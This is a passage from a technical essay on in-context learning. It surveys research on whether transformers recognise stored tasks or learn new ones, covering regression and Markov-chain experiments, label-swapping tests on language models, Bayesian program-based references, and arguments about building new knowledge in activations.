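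Kirsch and colleagues could not compare their network with the best possible recogniser. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose linear regression because both ideal predictors have exact formulas there. They drew M sets of eight coefficients at random and used only those M tasks in training. The memorising predictor averages the stored tasks, and gives task i a weight proportional to

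exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Raventós and colleagues set σ² to 0.25, so a stored task that misses one label by 1 has its weight divided by about 7. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which makes no use of the list.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, performing close to ideally on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did. A longer list of tasks makes even a pure recogniser better at new ones, but the transformer did far better than that, which rules out the explanation that worked for the ten coins.

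Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. After training on 32 tasks, the transformer did no better on these than the memorising predictor. With 1,024 training tasks it did better, though still worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it equalled ridge regression. It also beat a predictor that replaced each stored task with a small cloud of similar tasks, even when the size of the cloud was chosen to work best on new tasks, so a blurred memory of the training tasks doesn't explain its success.

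They then gave the network more training examples of each task, without adding tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this favoured memorisation, as one would expect. Above the threshold, the extra training instead made the network more like ridge regression. When they increased the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

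### Fit against complexity

These results are puzzling because outer training only minimises training loss, and a network that switches to ridge regression has a higher training loss than the memorising predictor.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. A program that memorises coins has to contain their biases, so it grows with each coin added to the list. The program for the generalising predictor needs only the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), however many coins there are. Networks tend to learn simple solutions first, and move to complicated ones when the data give enough reason. Wurgaft and colleagues write the log odds in favour of memorising, after N training steps, as

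γ N¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − ΔC

Here ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average training loss, and ΔC is its extra complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence from training builds up, and β sets how heavily complexity counts within ΔC. The network's forecast is then an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted according to these odds.

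Early in training N is small, so ΔC dominates and the network generalises. Later the first term overtakes ΔC and the network memorises. Adding tasks delays this switch because it raises ΔC and also lowers ΔL as the two predictors come to agree. The switch happens when N equals (ΔC/γΔL) raised to the power 1/(1 − α). If α is ½ and adding tasks doubles ΔC and halves ΔL, the ratio becomes four times as large, and the switch happens at an N sixteen times as large.

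Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a simple classification task, and on drawing coloured balls from urns, which extends the coin example to more than two outcomes. After fitting the three constants to part of the data, they predicted the transformers' outputs across training very closely, accounting for 97% of the variance on average in regression. But the formula describes only outputs, and only on sequences from the training tasks. A network could match a weighted average of two forecasts without calculating either forecast separately.

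The formula also implies that a network with many training tasks should still drift towards memorising, but very slowly. Wurgaft and colleagues found this drift in the urn experiments, and they reject the 2023 claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training favours the general solution. Raventós and colleagues had checked for a return to memorising by training a smaller network for four times as long as usual, and saw none. Both teams could train for only a limited time, so neither result shows what would eventually happen.

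### Different priors, same rule

Raventós and colleagues call learning above their threshold "non-Bayesian" because the transformer departs from the posterior predictive for its actual training tasks. But ridge regression is also a posterior predictive, with a bell-shaped prior over all possible coefficients, whereas the memorising predictor's prior covers only the M stored tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on what one assumes about the network.

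We therefore can't infer anything about task learning from a network's agreement with Bayesian prediction until we specify the prior. Predictive Monte Carlo can recover the prior by sampling long sequences from the network, starting from an empty prompt. A network that had memorised two coins, with 20% and 80% chances of heads, would generate sequences with roughly those percentages of heads, while a network with a uniform prior would generate every percentage equally often.

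Aswadi and colleagues applied the method this way to transformers with known lists of training tasks. For a network trained on eight regression tasks, the recovered prior clustered around those eight. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posteriors became less like the memorising predictor's and more like the generalising predictor's. In the urn experiment, with prompts of 16 draws, this shift showed in the posteriors but not in the forecasts. Comparing forecasts alone can therefore miss a change from recognition to learning.

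### Two circuits for the same data

Another way to tell the strategies apart is to look inside the network. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, introduced a task that has proved useful for this. They trained a two-layer transformer on ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain is a table of 100 transition probabilities, and the training list contained between 4 and 2,048 tables.

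A memorising predictor identifies which stored table the sequence came from. A generalising predictor counts transitions in the context. If state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 7 has followed it 8 times, it gives state 7 a probability of (8 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.3 after the next 3, which is the coin rule extended to ten outcomes. Both strategies have a cruder version that ignores order and uses only how often each state has appeared. Park and colleagues found that a weighted mixture of these four algorithms reproduced the transformer's forecasts almost exactly. They conclude that the term "in-context learning" covers several algorithms, and that findings from one training set-up may not apply to another.

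Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the parts of the network that carry out each algorithm. They replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the forecasts changed. The connections that affected the forecasts formed a different circuit for each of the four algorithms.

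The circuit that counts transitions is an induction head, a mechanism that researchers first identified in large language models. Suppose that the sequence so far is A B A C A B A, and the network has to predict what follows the last A:

1. The first attention layer copies into each position the state that came just before it. The first B, the C and the second B are now each marked "after A".
2. The second attention layer compares the current state, A, with these marks and selects the three positions that match.
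3. It averages the states at those positions, which gives a forecast of 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C.

Nothing in this procedure refers to a stored chain, so it works equally well on any table of transition probabilities.

Gibson and colleagues call the other circuit a task recognition head. Its first attention layer also pairs neighbouring states. The next part of the network turns each pair, such as A–B or B–A, into a list of numbers, and the second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence. This average, called a task vector, summarises which chain the sequence probably came from. The last part of the network combines the task vector with the current state and returns the matching row of the stored table. Averaging over pairs is enough to identify the chain because the log-probability of a sequence under any stored chain is a sum with one term for each neighbouring pair.

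To check this account, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then forecast according to the first chain's table, even though its context came from the second. They also trained simple decoders to read the task vectors, and found that the vectors encoded the probability of each stored chain rather than the transition frequencies. These results are direct evidence of recognition, and much stronger evidence than a match between forecasts.

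Recognition and learning also pose different problems for testing a model. A recogniser can only call up behaviour that outer training stored, so a tester with a full list of tasks could in principle check all of it. But an induction head also produces suitable forecasts for chains that weren't on any list. Neither circuit represents an objective or searches for outputs that serve one, so even a clear case of task learning doesn't make the network a mesa-optimizer.

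### Two thresholds

Which circuit a network ends up with depends on the number of training chains and the length of training. All the networks start by counting how often each state appears, and then they diverge:

| Training chains | What happens after the early counting stage |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network learns to identify the stored chains |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | An induction head forms, and later gives way to identification |
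| More than about 7,000 | An induction head forms and remains |

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between forming an induction head and memorising the chains. The time an induction head takes to form doesn't depend on the number of chains, while memorising takes longer when there are more of them. The network's output mixes the predictions of the competing circuits. Whichever circuit predicts better gets more weight, so it receives more of the gradient and improves faster. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

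They tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the induction head's development, without changing the network's structure, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving part of the network the identity of the chain each sequence came from, raised the threshold tenfold. They also trained 64 networks, with different random starting weights, on 94 chains. Some soon formed an induction head, while others still had none after 50,000 training steps.

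The upper threshold appears to be a limit on capacity. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into forecasts reduced this limit by a factor of ten. Between the two thresholds, generalisation is temporary. The induction head forms first, but identification can reach a lower training loss, so the network eventually switches to it and becomes worse at new chains. Gibson and colleagues compare this to overfitting. Close to the upper threshold, halving the distance to it makes the switch take about four times as long.

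The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no experiment can run long enough to show that a network never memorises. Another estimate, based on the fraction of chains that networks had memorised, is about 5,000. But a capacity limit would help explain the disagreement about regression. Below the limit, networks drift back towards memorising, as Wurgaft and colleagues predict. Above it, they may keep the general solution however long they train, as Raventós and colleagues propose.

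Whether a network memorises before or after it generalises also varies between tasks. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on scrambled pictures of clothing, its performance stayed almost flat for about 35,000 training steps, then suddenly improved. During the flat period, the network memorised small regularities in its training data and became slightly worse at new tasks. When the researchers gave some of the training data a fixed order of labels, which is easy to memorise, the flat period disappeared and general learning followed smoothly.

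### A difference in kind or in degree

The two circuits are a problem for the simplest version of Shah's continuum, because near the lower threshold, networks with the same architecture and data end up with one mechanism or the other, and few fall in between. Whether a small transformer like these recognises its task or learns it can therefore have a definite answer.

A sudden change during training is weaker evidence of a difference in kind. An induction head works only if the first layer attends to the preceding state and the second layer matches on it. Each ability is almost useless without the other, so the loss barely changes while both are weak. In a simplified transformer, Gibson and colleagues showed that faint regularities in the data strengthen both abilities slowly and steadily until the loss drops sharply, with the weights changing gradually throughout.

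Memorising and generalising can also alternate in a model that has no circuits. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied kernel machines, which compute a fixed set of features from their input and learn only how to weight them. They trained these models on the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues, with 16 training tasks. As the amount of data grew, the models first learned the average of the training tasks, then approached ridge regression and did well on new tasks, and finally moved back towards the 16 memorised tasks. The experiments used up to 50,000 training examples, and the rest of the curve comes from a theory that closely matched the experimental results.

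According to Turnbull and Simon, the generalising solution is approximately the memorising solution with its more complicated terms left out. The two coins show how this can happen. The memorising forecast is almost a step function of the number of heads in 100 tosses. It is close to 0.2 up to 48 heads, exactly 0.5 at 50, and close to 0.8 from 52. Now suppose that a model trained on the same two coins has so far learned only the best straight line through these points, in the sense of least squared error. The line depends only on the mean and variance of the two biases, which are 0.5 and 0.09. After 60 heads, it gives

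0.5 + (0.09/0.0916) × 0.1 ≈ 0.598

This is almost exactly the generalising forecast of 61/102, but the model reached it by underfitting and has not learned anything about coins with a bias of 0.6. If training continues, the line will bend into the step, and the forecast after 60 heads will rise to 0.8.

Turnbull and Simon also experimented on transformers. Removing the finer statistical structure from the set of training tasks, without changing the number of tasks, substantially delayed memorisation, so the number of tasks is not the only thing that determines how long a network generalises. Their work shows that the function a model computes can move smoothly from general to specialised, whatever the underlying mechanisms. It doesn't show that transformers lack separate circuits, since inserting a task vector changed forecasts as the circuit account predicts.

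Even the recognition circuit can either recognise a trained task or learn a new one, depending on the training data. In a simplified model of the circuit, which cannot form an induction head, Gibson and colleagues made the task vector large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. The model still identified stored chains when trained on few chains, but when trained on very many, it read the transition frequencies from the task vector and predicted new chains almost perfectly.

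The induction head is also far less general than the forecaster at the top of Demski's ladder. In Demski's repeating cycle of rain, rain, sun, a rainy day is followed by rain half the time and by sun the other half. A predictor that counts only which state follows which will therefore give a 50% chance of rain after every rainy day, however long the cycle continues, although anyone who remembers the last two days can forecast perfectly. The two-layer transformers were trained on Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one, so learning to use longer patterns would not have improved their predictions. They can learn any of infinitely many new chains, but their prior gives no weight to patterns that depend on more than the current state, just as the two-coin network's prior gives none to a coin with a bias of 0.6.

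## What language models take from examples in a prompt

Unlike the small networks, language models have no known list of training tasks. To find out what the models take from examples, researchers need prompts in which stored knowledge and the examples would lead to different answers.

### Learning a task or locating it

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, by putting solved examples in its prompt. A prompt with many examples (typically 10 to 100) is called "few-shot", and one with only an instruction is called "zero-shot". On the general-knowledge questions of the TriviaQA benchmark, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% few-shot. Examples of other questions can't supply a missing fact, so GPT-3 probably gained something else from them, such as the expected form of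 an answer.

Brown and colleagues called this process meta-learning. A footnote in their paper explains that the term covers both learning new tasks while reading the prompt and recognising patterns from training, although the name suggests only the first. They thought the balance between the two varied from task to task. GPT-3 must have learned translation in training, while unscrambling words and using invented words seemed most likely to be new. They searched the training text for their word puzzles and found mostly trivial matches, such as "kayak = kayak", so GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers, though it may well have read other word puzzles.

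In *GPT-3*, a critical review of the paper, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) objected to the arithmetic tests, which gave the model 50 correct sums before each question. nostalgebraist argued that if GPT-3 already knew addition, the examples could only help it "locate the task", so a few should have been enough, and asked what the fiftieth sum could rule out that the first 49 had not. GPT-3 might instead be able to work out the rules of any formal system from examples, including false arithmetics in which "+" means something else. nostalgebraist doubted this, and ordinary sums couldn't test it.

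Examples late in a prompt can still help a model that knows addition. The same writer, now signing as nost, points out in a later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), that outer training rewards a model for continuing a text as its author would, mistakes included. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two kinds of author, one who never makes a mistake and one who gets 10% of sums wrong. Ten correct sums lower the probability of the careless author from 50% to 26%, and fifty lower it to 0.5%. The model's probability for the right answer therefore rises from 0.95 to 0.974 and then to 0.9995, although the model has learned nothing about addition.

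The essay also argues that a few-shot score depends on both how well a model identifies the task in the prompt and how well it can do that task. Larger models tend to be better at both, so a higher score doesn't show which ability has improved.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) argues that examples in a prompt mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned, and tests this on translation from French to English. On a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights, a prompt with little more than the names of the two languages and the French sentence scored 33.3, while ten examples in the style of the original GPT-3 paper scored 27.9. Adding one example to the short prompt lowered its score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story. On a smaller version, however, the short prompt did slightly worse than the ten examples. Translation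 is an easy case for the argument, since Brown and colleagues had already said that GPT-3 must have learned it in training.

### Changing the labels

Researchers then altered the examples. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and the model has to label a new one. Researchers can make the labels random, swap them, or replace them with a code of meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". The table shows what two extreme kinds of model would do. Answers count as correct if they match the true labels or, in the last row, the code used in the examples.

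| Labels in the examples | Model that only recognises the task | Model that only learns from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Random | High accuracy | About 50% |
| Swapped | High accuracy | Far below 50% |
| Meaningless words | About 50% | High accuracy |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts whose examples had random labels. According to *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2025), the study tested 12 models on classification tasks and found that changing the labels didn't affect performance. Min, Lyu and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. This is good evidence that the models were recognising those tasks, but it doesn't show that they couldn't learn from labels, because a model that can already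 tell whether a review is positive has little to gain from them.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on seven language tasks with swapped or meaningless labels, usually giving 16 examples of each class. When they swapped every label in the examples, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the examples. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models stayed at about 50% or above. When the labels were replaced with words like "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more.

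A model must use the examples to follow swapped labels, but it may not need to learn much from them. If it can already tell good reviews from bad ones, it only has to work out which of the two classes is "foo". Wei and colleagues also tested whether models could classify lists of numbers by a linear rule, where neither the labels nor the inputs offered any verbal clue. The largest models did better than chance, which is stronger evidence that they learned the task from the examples.

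Swapped labels are also an unreliable test of whether a model can learn. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning meaningless labels. But when the labels were swapped, its accuracy against the original labels never fell below 50%, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. A model that can learn a new labelling may therefore still give more weight to the ordinary meaning of the words.

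In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues proposed the terms task recognition and task learning for the two abilities. Nafar and colleagues attribute some of the differences between their findings and that paper's to the paper's use of simple classification tasks and older models, such as the Ada version of GPT-3.

### Numbers instead of labels

Nafar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on predicting used-car prices, insurance costs and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, using a real dataset for each. Each model read 10, 30 or 100 examples with up to three features each, such as a car's mileage, and predicted the number for a new case. Some prompts used the real names of the features, and others called them only "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on. As a control, the researchers kept the real names but replaced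 the prices, costs or chances in the examples with random numbers.

The models performed worst when the example outputs were random numbers, and adding more of these examples made performance worse. These models were therefore using the outputs in the examples, unlike the models in the 2022 study. With correct outputs and anonymous features, they predicted better than always guessing the average.

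Real names helped most when there were only 10 examples. In that case the models generally beat ridge regression and random forests, two standard statistical methods that learn only from the examples. With 100 examples, the names made little difference and all the methods performed about equally well.

Nafar and colleagues conclude that models combine retrieval with learning, and that the prompt shifts the balance between them. They think knowledge was so useful in the 2022 tasks that it hid any effect of learning. The change of task may explain the different results as much as the change of models does, since a model can often judge a review without any labels but can't guess an insurance bill to the dollar. However, they mention a 2024 study in which Llama 2 did no better than chance, even with 40 examples, after the experimenters replaced the inputs with other text. Newer models learned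 well under similar conditions.

Hiding the names didn't guarantee that a task was new to the models. In the car and insurance data, accuracy with anonymous features rose as the researchers added features, but the gains didn't match how informative each feature was. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models had seen these numbers during training. They found no such effect in the admissions data, which they considered the least likely to have been in the training text.

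### A definition and nine artificial tasks

de Wynter used artificial tasks to reduce the role of stored knowledge. The paper begins with a formal argument based on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Let c be the correct rule for sorting inputs into two classes, and let a learner f see examples drawn from a distribution P. In de Wynter's version, f has learned c if, for test data E from any distribution Q over the same inputs,

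Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where the error is the fraction of wrong answers, and ε and δ are both below ½.

This definition does not require the learner to store what it has observed in any particular place. A frozen model that receives labelled examples and a new input can therefore be f, and in-context learning counts as learning whenever the error is small enough, which only experiments can determine.

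The definition also doesn't clearly separate learning from prior knowledge. Valiant's framework requires a learner to succeed for every rule in a class, so the learner needs examples to find out which rule applies. De Wynter replaces the class with a single rule. Read literally, the definition then counts a program that already contained the rule as having learned it, even if the program used no examples. The experiments therefore have to rule out prior knowledge.

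Eight of the nine tasks have yes-or-no answers. They include deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether it contains "abcabb", whether one string is the reverse of another, and whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. The ninth is to find the final balance in a vending machine. de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with up to 100 examples and several styles of prompt, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model.

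Accuracy rose with more examples in every prompt style and was usually highest with 50 to 100. When prompts contained only examples, it rose by about 8 percentage points at each step from 2 examples to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Part of the early increase came from models learning the answer format rather than the task. On one yes-or-no maze task, average accuracy was 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 9% mainly reflects answers in the wrong format, which scored zero.

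The wording of the instructions mattered less as the number of examples grew. When random words replaced the instructions, the models did badly at first but ended close to their performance with normal prompts. Performance still varied greatly between similar tasks. The best result, averaged over the models, was 94% for finding "abcabb" but only 63% for the maze exit, although a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can do both tasks. Reversal reached 61%, and the vending-machine balance 16%.

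de Wynter also made the test items increasingly unlike the examples. Accuracy fell by an average of about 0.6 points per step over four steps, and by 1.4 points when the model wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points per step in that style, or about 11 points in all. de Wynter attributes this limited generality to the models' reliance on statistical regularities in the prompt.

### Poor learning or no learning

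De Wynter also trained conventional programs, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, on 2,000 examples per task. They too became less accurate on unfamiliar test items in every task where they were tried, except the one about even numbers of zeros. Few people would deny that a decision tree learns from data, so this fragility alone does not show that the language models never learned the tasks.

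A learner can also find a rule that fits every example but fails elsewhere. Suppose every example string has ten symbols, each a zero or a one, and the correct rule is to answer yes if the number of zeros is even. A learner that answers yes if the number of ones is even will get every ten-symbol string right, because the two counts add up to ten and so are both even or both odd. It will get every eleven-symbol string wrong. The learner has learned something from the examples, but they fit both rules, so they can't show which one is correct.

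If a model ignored its examples, its accuracy would not depend on how closely they resembled the test items, unless the unfamiliar items were also harder. The vending-machine balance task comes closest to this, since accuracy barely changed with the number of examples or their resemblance to the test items. De Wynter calls this a complete inability to learn the task. On the other tasks, the drop in accuracy indicates a model that learns from its examples, but poorly.

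The verdict also depends on the standard for learning. In the usual form of PAC learning, the test items come from the same distribution as the examples, whereas de Wynter requires success on any distribution. Many ordinary learning algorithms would fail this stricter test. De Wynter didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but expects them to do better but still be fragile.

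### An exact standard from short programs

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (August 2026), Ozelim and Zenil present a test that calculates how strongly the examples support each possible answer. They defined a tiny programming language with five instructions for moving along a tape of zeros and ones and changing the digits. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight. In the simplest version, a program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ).

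The reference predicts the output for a new input by discarding every program that contradicts an example, then adding up the weights of the remaining programs that give each answer. If only two programs remain, one of length 4 that predicts 1 and one of length 6 that predicts 0, their weights are 1/16 and 1/64, so the reference gives 1 a probability of 80%. This is a posterior predictive distribution with short programs as the hypotheses.

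Ozelim and Zenil did 105 test runs on models with 0.8 billion to 675 billion weights and on commercial models such as GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 and Claude Fable 5. These models are much newer than those in the earlier studies, though stronger ones have appeared since. In one kind of task, a model received up to eight examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and predicted the program's output for another input. In the other, it predicted a program's output one symbol at a time, including where the output would end.

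The reference answered 98% of the hidden-program questions correctly after four examples and all of them after five. The language models averaged 62% after eight, and the best reached 92%. The models' probabilities were much further from the reference's than you would expect from their accuracy. Ozelim and Zenil scored the match on a scale where 1 is perfect, ½ is what random keystrokes get, and 0 is the worst possible forecast. Of the 81 runs with usable probabilities, 78 scored below ½. One version of GPT-5.6 answered 86% correctly but scored only 0.33.

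A score below ½ doesn't mean that a model would have done better by guessing. The prompts said that a fixed program had produced the data but didn't describe the programming language or the preference for short programs, so the models could have been updating correctly from different prior beliefs. The martingale test of Falck and colleagues has the same difficulty. Ozelim and Zenil had also selected tasks to balance the length and complexity of the outputs, so the reference was no longer the ideal forecaster for them. On the symbol-by-symbol tasks, 39 of 80 runs predicted the actual symbols better than the reference did. Most of the mismatch on those tasks was about where the output would end, but 69 runs still scored below random keystrokes when Ozelim and Zenil ignored that part of the mismatch.

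Whether a forecaster changes its answer depends less on the exact prior. Suppose three programs fit the examples so far. The true program has weight 1, a second with weight 3 gives the same answer to the question as the true one, and a third with weight 2 gives a different answer. The correct answer has probability 4/6. If the next example rules out the second program, this falls to 1/3, and a Bayesian forecaster switches to the wrong answer. It switches back once an example rules out the third.

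The reference lost a correct answer 46 times and gained one 406 times. Its losses all came at the first or second example, and it had recovered from every one by the last example. The language models lost a correct answer 6,545 times and gained one 13,702 times. Of the tasks a model had solved at some point, it got 24% wrong after eight examples. By then, the examples had usually left only one possible answer under the reference. When that happened, a forecaster certain that the answer came from one of these programs could no longer lose the correct answer, but one that allowed for noise or other programs still could.

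In the runs with detailed records, 41% of wrong answers exactly copied an output from the examples, and this rose to 70% after eight examples. But copying can't account for all the correct answers. The models still answered correctly 42% of the time in six tasks where the right answer never appeared among the example outputs.

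## Whether adaptation in activations can build new knowledge

Ozelim and Zenil asked language models to work out one small program from a few examples. Much human learning is more cumulative. A pupil learns to multiply, uses multiplication to understand fractions, and uses fractions to understand algebra. Under the fifth criterion, a procedure is a learning algorithm only if it can keep building on what it has learned, beyond the concepts that outer training supplied.

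Most language models don't build new knowledge in their activations because, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, a model that has two separate conversations on a topic normally remembers nothing of the first. Longer contexts and stored notes could fix that. But Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2026 essay that a deeper problem would remain, because keeping track of information is different from developing new ways to understand it.

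### Imitating a learner

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. Its neural network estimates how many points each joystick move will eventually bring. After a move, the program adjusts the weights to bring the estimate for that move closer to the points just scored plus the estimate for the best next move. It starts with random play and has no expert to copy, yet it keeps improving over about a million updates.

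Suppose that we train a transformer to predict this program's moves, using a record that runs from its first random moves to its last skilled ones. We then freeze the transformer and let it play. Byrnes asks whether it would go on improving for another ten million moves, until it used strategies that appear nowhere in the record. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't, for these reasons:

1. To go on improving as the program does, the transformer has to work out how the program would play after many more weight updates.
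2. Each update depends on the ones before, so the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out.
3. The transformer's own weights are frozen, so it would have to carry out those updates in its activations.
4. Outer training can only find the best imitation among the functions that a transformer can compute, and Byrnes thinks such a long simulation lies far outside them.

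An imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and would eventually identify the deep Q-network's own code, including its update rule. Byrnes accepts this, so Byrnes's argument is about what is practical. Byrnes also accepts that activations can reproduce a few weight updates, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues.

Byrnes's argument does not rule out storing knowledge in activations. In keeping with Cotter and Conwell's theorem, he grants that a hidden state of a billion numbers could in principle stand in for the billion weights of another learner. But he doubts that training would ever find such a network or that anyone could afford to run it.

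Algorithm distillation looks like a counterexample. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues recorded reinforcement learning agents as they improved, trained a transformer to predict the agents' actions from these long records, and froze its weights. The transformer then improved from one episode to the next on new tasks, sometimes faster than the agents it had imitated. One task was to find an invisible goal in a small dark room.

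Critics objected that the test tasks were simple and very similar to the training tasks. In the dark room, the transformer only has to learn from the records that agents wander until they score and then return to the same place. That rule works wherever the goal is, but it allows no further improvement once the agent goes straight there.

Byrnes also complains that this kind of research doesn't distinguish between learning a teacher's strategies and learning how the teacher learns. For example, someone might watch a friend lose at a video game all evening and finally win, then play and win almost immediately. The spectator improves much faster than the friend did, but only by copying the winning strategy.

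Byrnes proposed a cleaner test, in which the record stops before the teacher has finished improving. Suppose a teacher climbs from 0 to 100 points but the record ends at 40. A transformer that has copied strategies should level off near 40, while one that has learned the teacher's learning rule should keep climbing. Byrnes knew of no experiment in which a transformer had kept climbing. One reader offered a graph from a later paper, but withdrew it when Byrnes pointed out that the transformer had probably trained on a longer record than the graph showed. Another reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 pulls of UCB, the slot-machine strategy, and reported that the network kept learning until the hundredth pull. A learned rule can therefore keep working past the length of the records it was learned from, at least on a problem that needs only counts and averages.

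### A textbook of unfamiliar words

Transformers have a tighter limit than recurrent networks. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for earlier words, but nothing from the layers above it. If the fortieth layer computes the meaning of a sentence, the tenth layer can't use that result when it processes the next sentence. A chain of dependent steps therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the text is. If each layer carried out one gradient step, a transformer with 100 layers could carry out about 100 in sequence, compared with a million for the deep Q-network.

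Byrnes illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Researchers remove every trace of linear algebra from a language model's training data, train the model on the rest, and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. Could the model answer hard questions that the books don't cover and develop the subject further?

Byrnes predicts that it couldn't, because the subject's concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector, for example, is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, which means little to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is or how to multiply with one. A human student can spend weeks on matrices before turning to eigenvectors, and by then the student's brain has changed. The frozen model has to predict a useful next word from the unfamiliar words in a single pass through its layers, and it then has to predict the word after that with the same weights and the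 same unfamiliar books.

Nobody has run this experiment, but *Introducing talkie* describes something similar. Researchers gave Python programming problems to language models trained only on text from before 1931, with a few Python functions in the prompt as examples. In one success, the problem included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by repeating the same line with a minus sign in place of the plus. Python's notation didn't exist in 1930, but subtraction and ciphers are much older, and changing one sign doesn't require a chain of new concepts.

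### Notes to oneself

Several readers of the essay replied that a model which writes out its reasoning isn't limited to a single pass. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so conclusions from the last layer can reach the first. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can go through up to a million layers in sequence. But with a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits. The 10,000 tokens therefore carry at most about 170,000 bits, compared with 32 million bits in a million weights stored at 32 bits each.

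One of these readers also argued that stored keys and values can substitute for updated weights. Suppose the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation. When it processes the full stop at the end, its early layers could store a compact representation of the whole idea, which the model could look up later. The reader thought that current models were bad at this and that ordinary training on text might not teach it, but that reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward it. A model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, to try several versions, and to notice when one hasn't helped. The reader conceded that such training would be very inefficient.

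Byrnes answered that the model's notes are just more textbook material. The model must read the books and notes together in one pass, and if it can't learn eigenvectors from any text in one pass, it can't learn them from its own notes either. Byrnes compared this with a student sending her finished notes back in time to her earlier self. The earlier self would still need weeks of study to make sense of them.

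This answer assumes that using a result takes about as many steps as working it out, which isn't always true. After thousands of tokens of theory, the model might leave itself a note that a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) stretches its eigenvectors by the factors λ that solve

λ² − (a + d)λ + (ad − bc) = 0

For the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), this becomes λ² − 4λ + 3 = 0, so the factors are 1 and 3. A later pass can find them with school algebra, without repeating the theory. Byrnes would probably say that following a recipe isn't understanding. Byrnes has made a similar point about a model that uses its context to emulate a computer step by step. To extend the subject, the model would also have to know which recipe to use and why. Still, notes can reduce the number of steps a later pass needs, so the number of layers doesn't by itself determine whether the model can build new knowledge.

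The comparison with the time-travelling student also fails in one respect. Most of what she has learned is in her brain and not in her notes. A frozen transformer's complete context leaves out nothing, and a fresh copy that receives it will give exactly the same probabilities for the next word. If a frozen model ever came to understand a new field during a long run, its context at that point would be the kind of text that Byrnes thinks can't exist.

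### New mathematics

Byrnes also cites evidence from existing models. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would be odd if models could easily learn new concepts from their context. Some researchers doing highly original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. By Byrnes's account, mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

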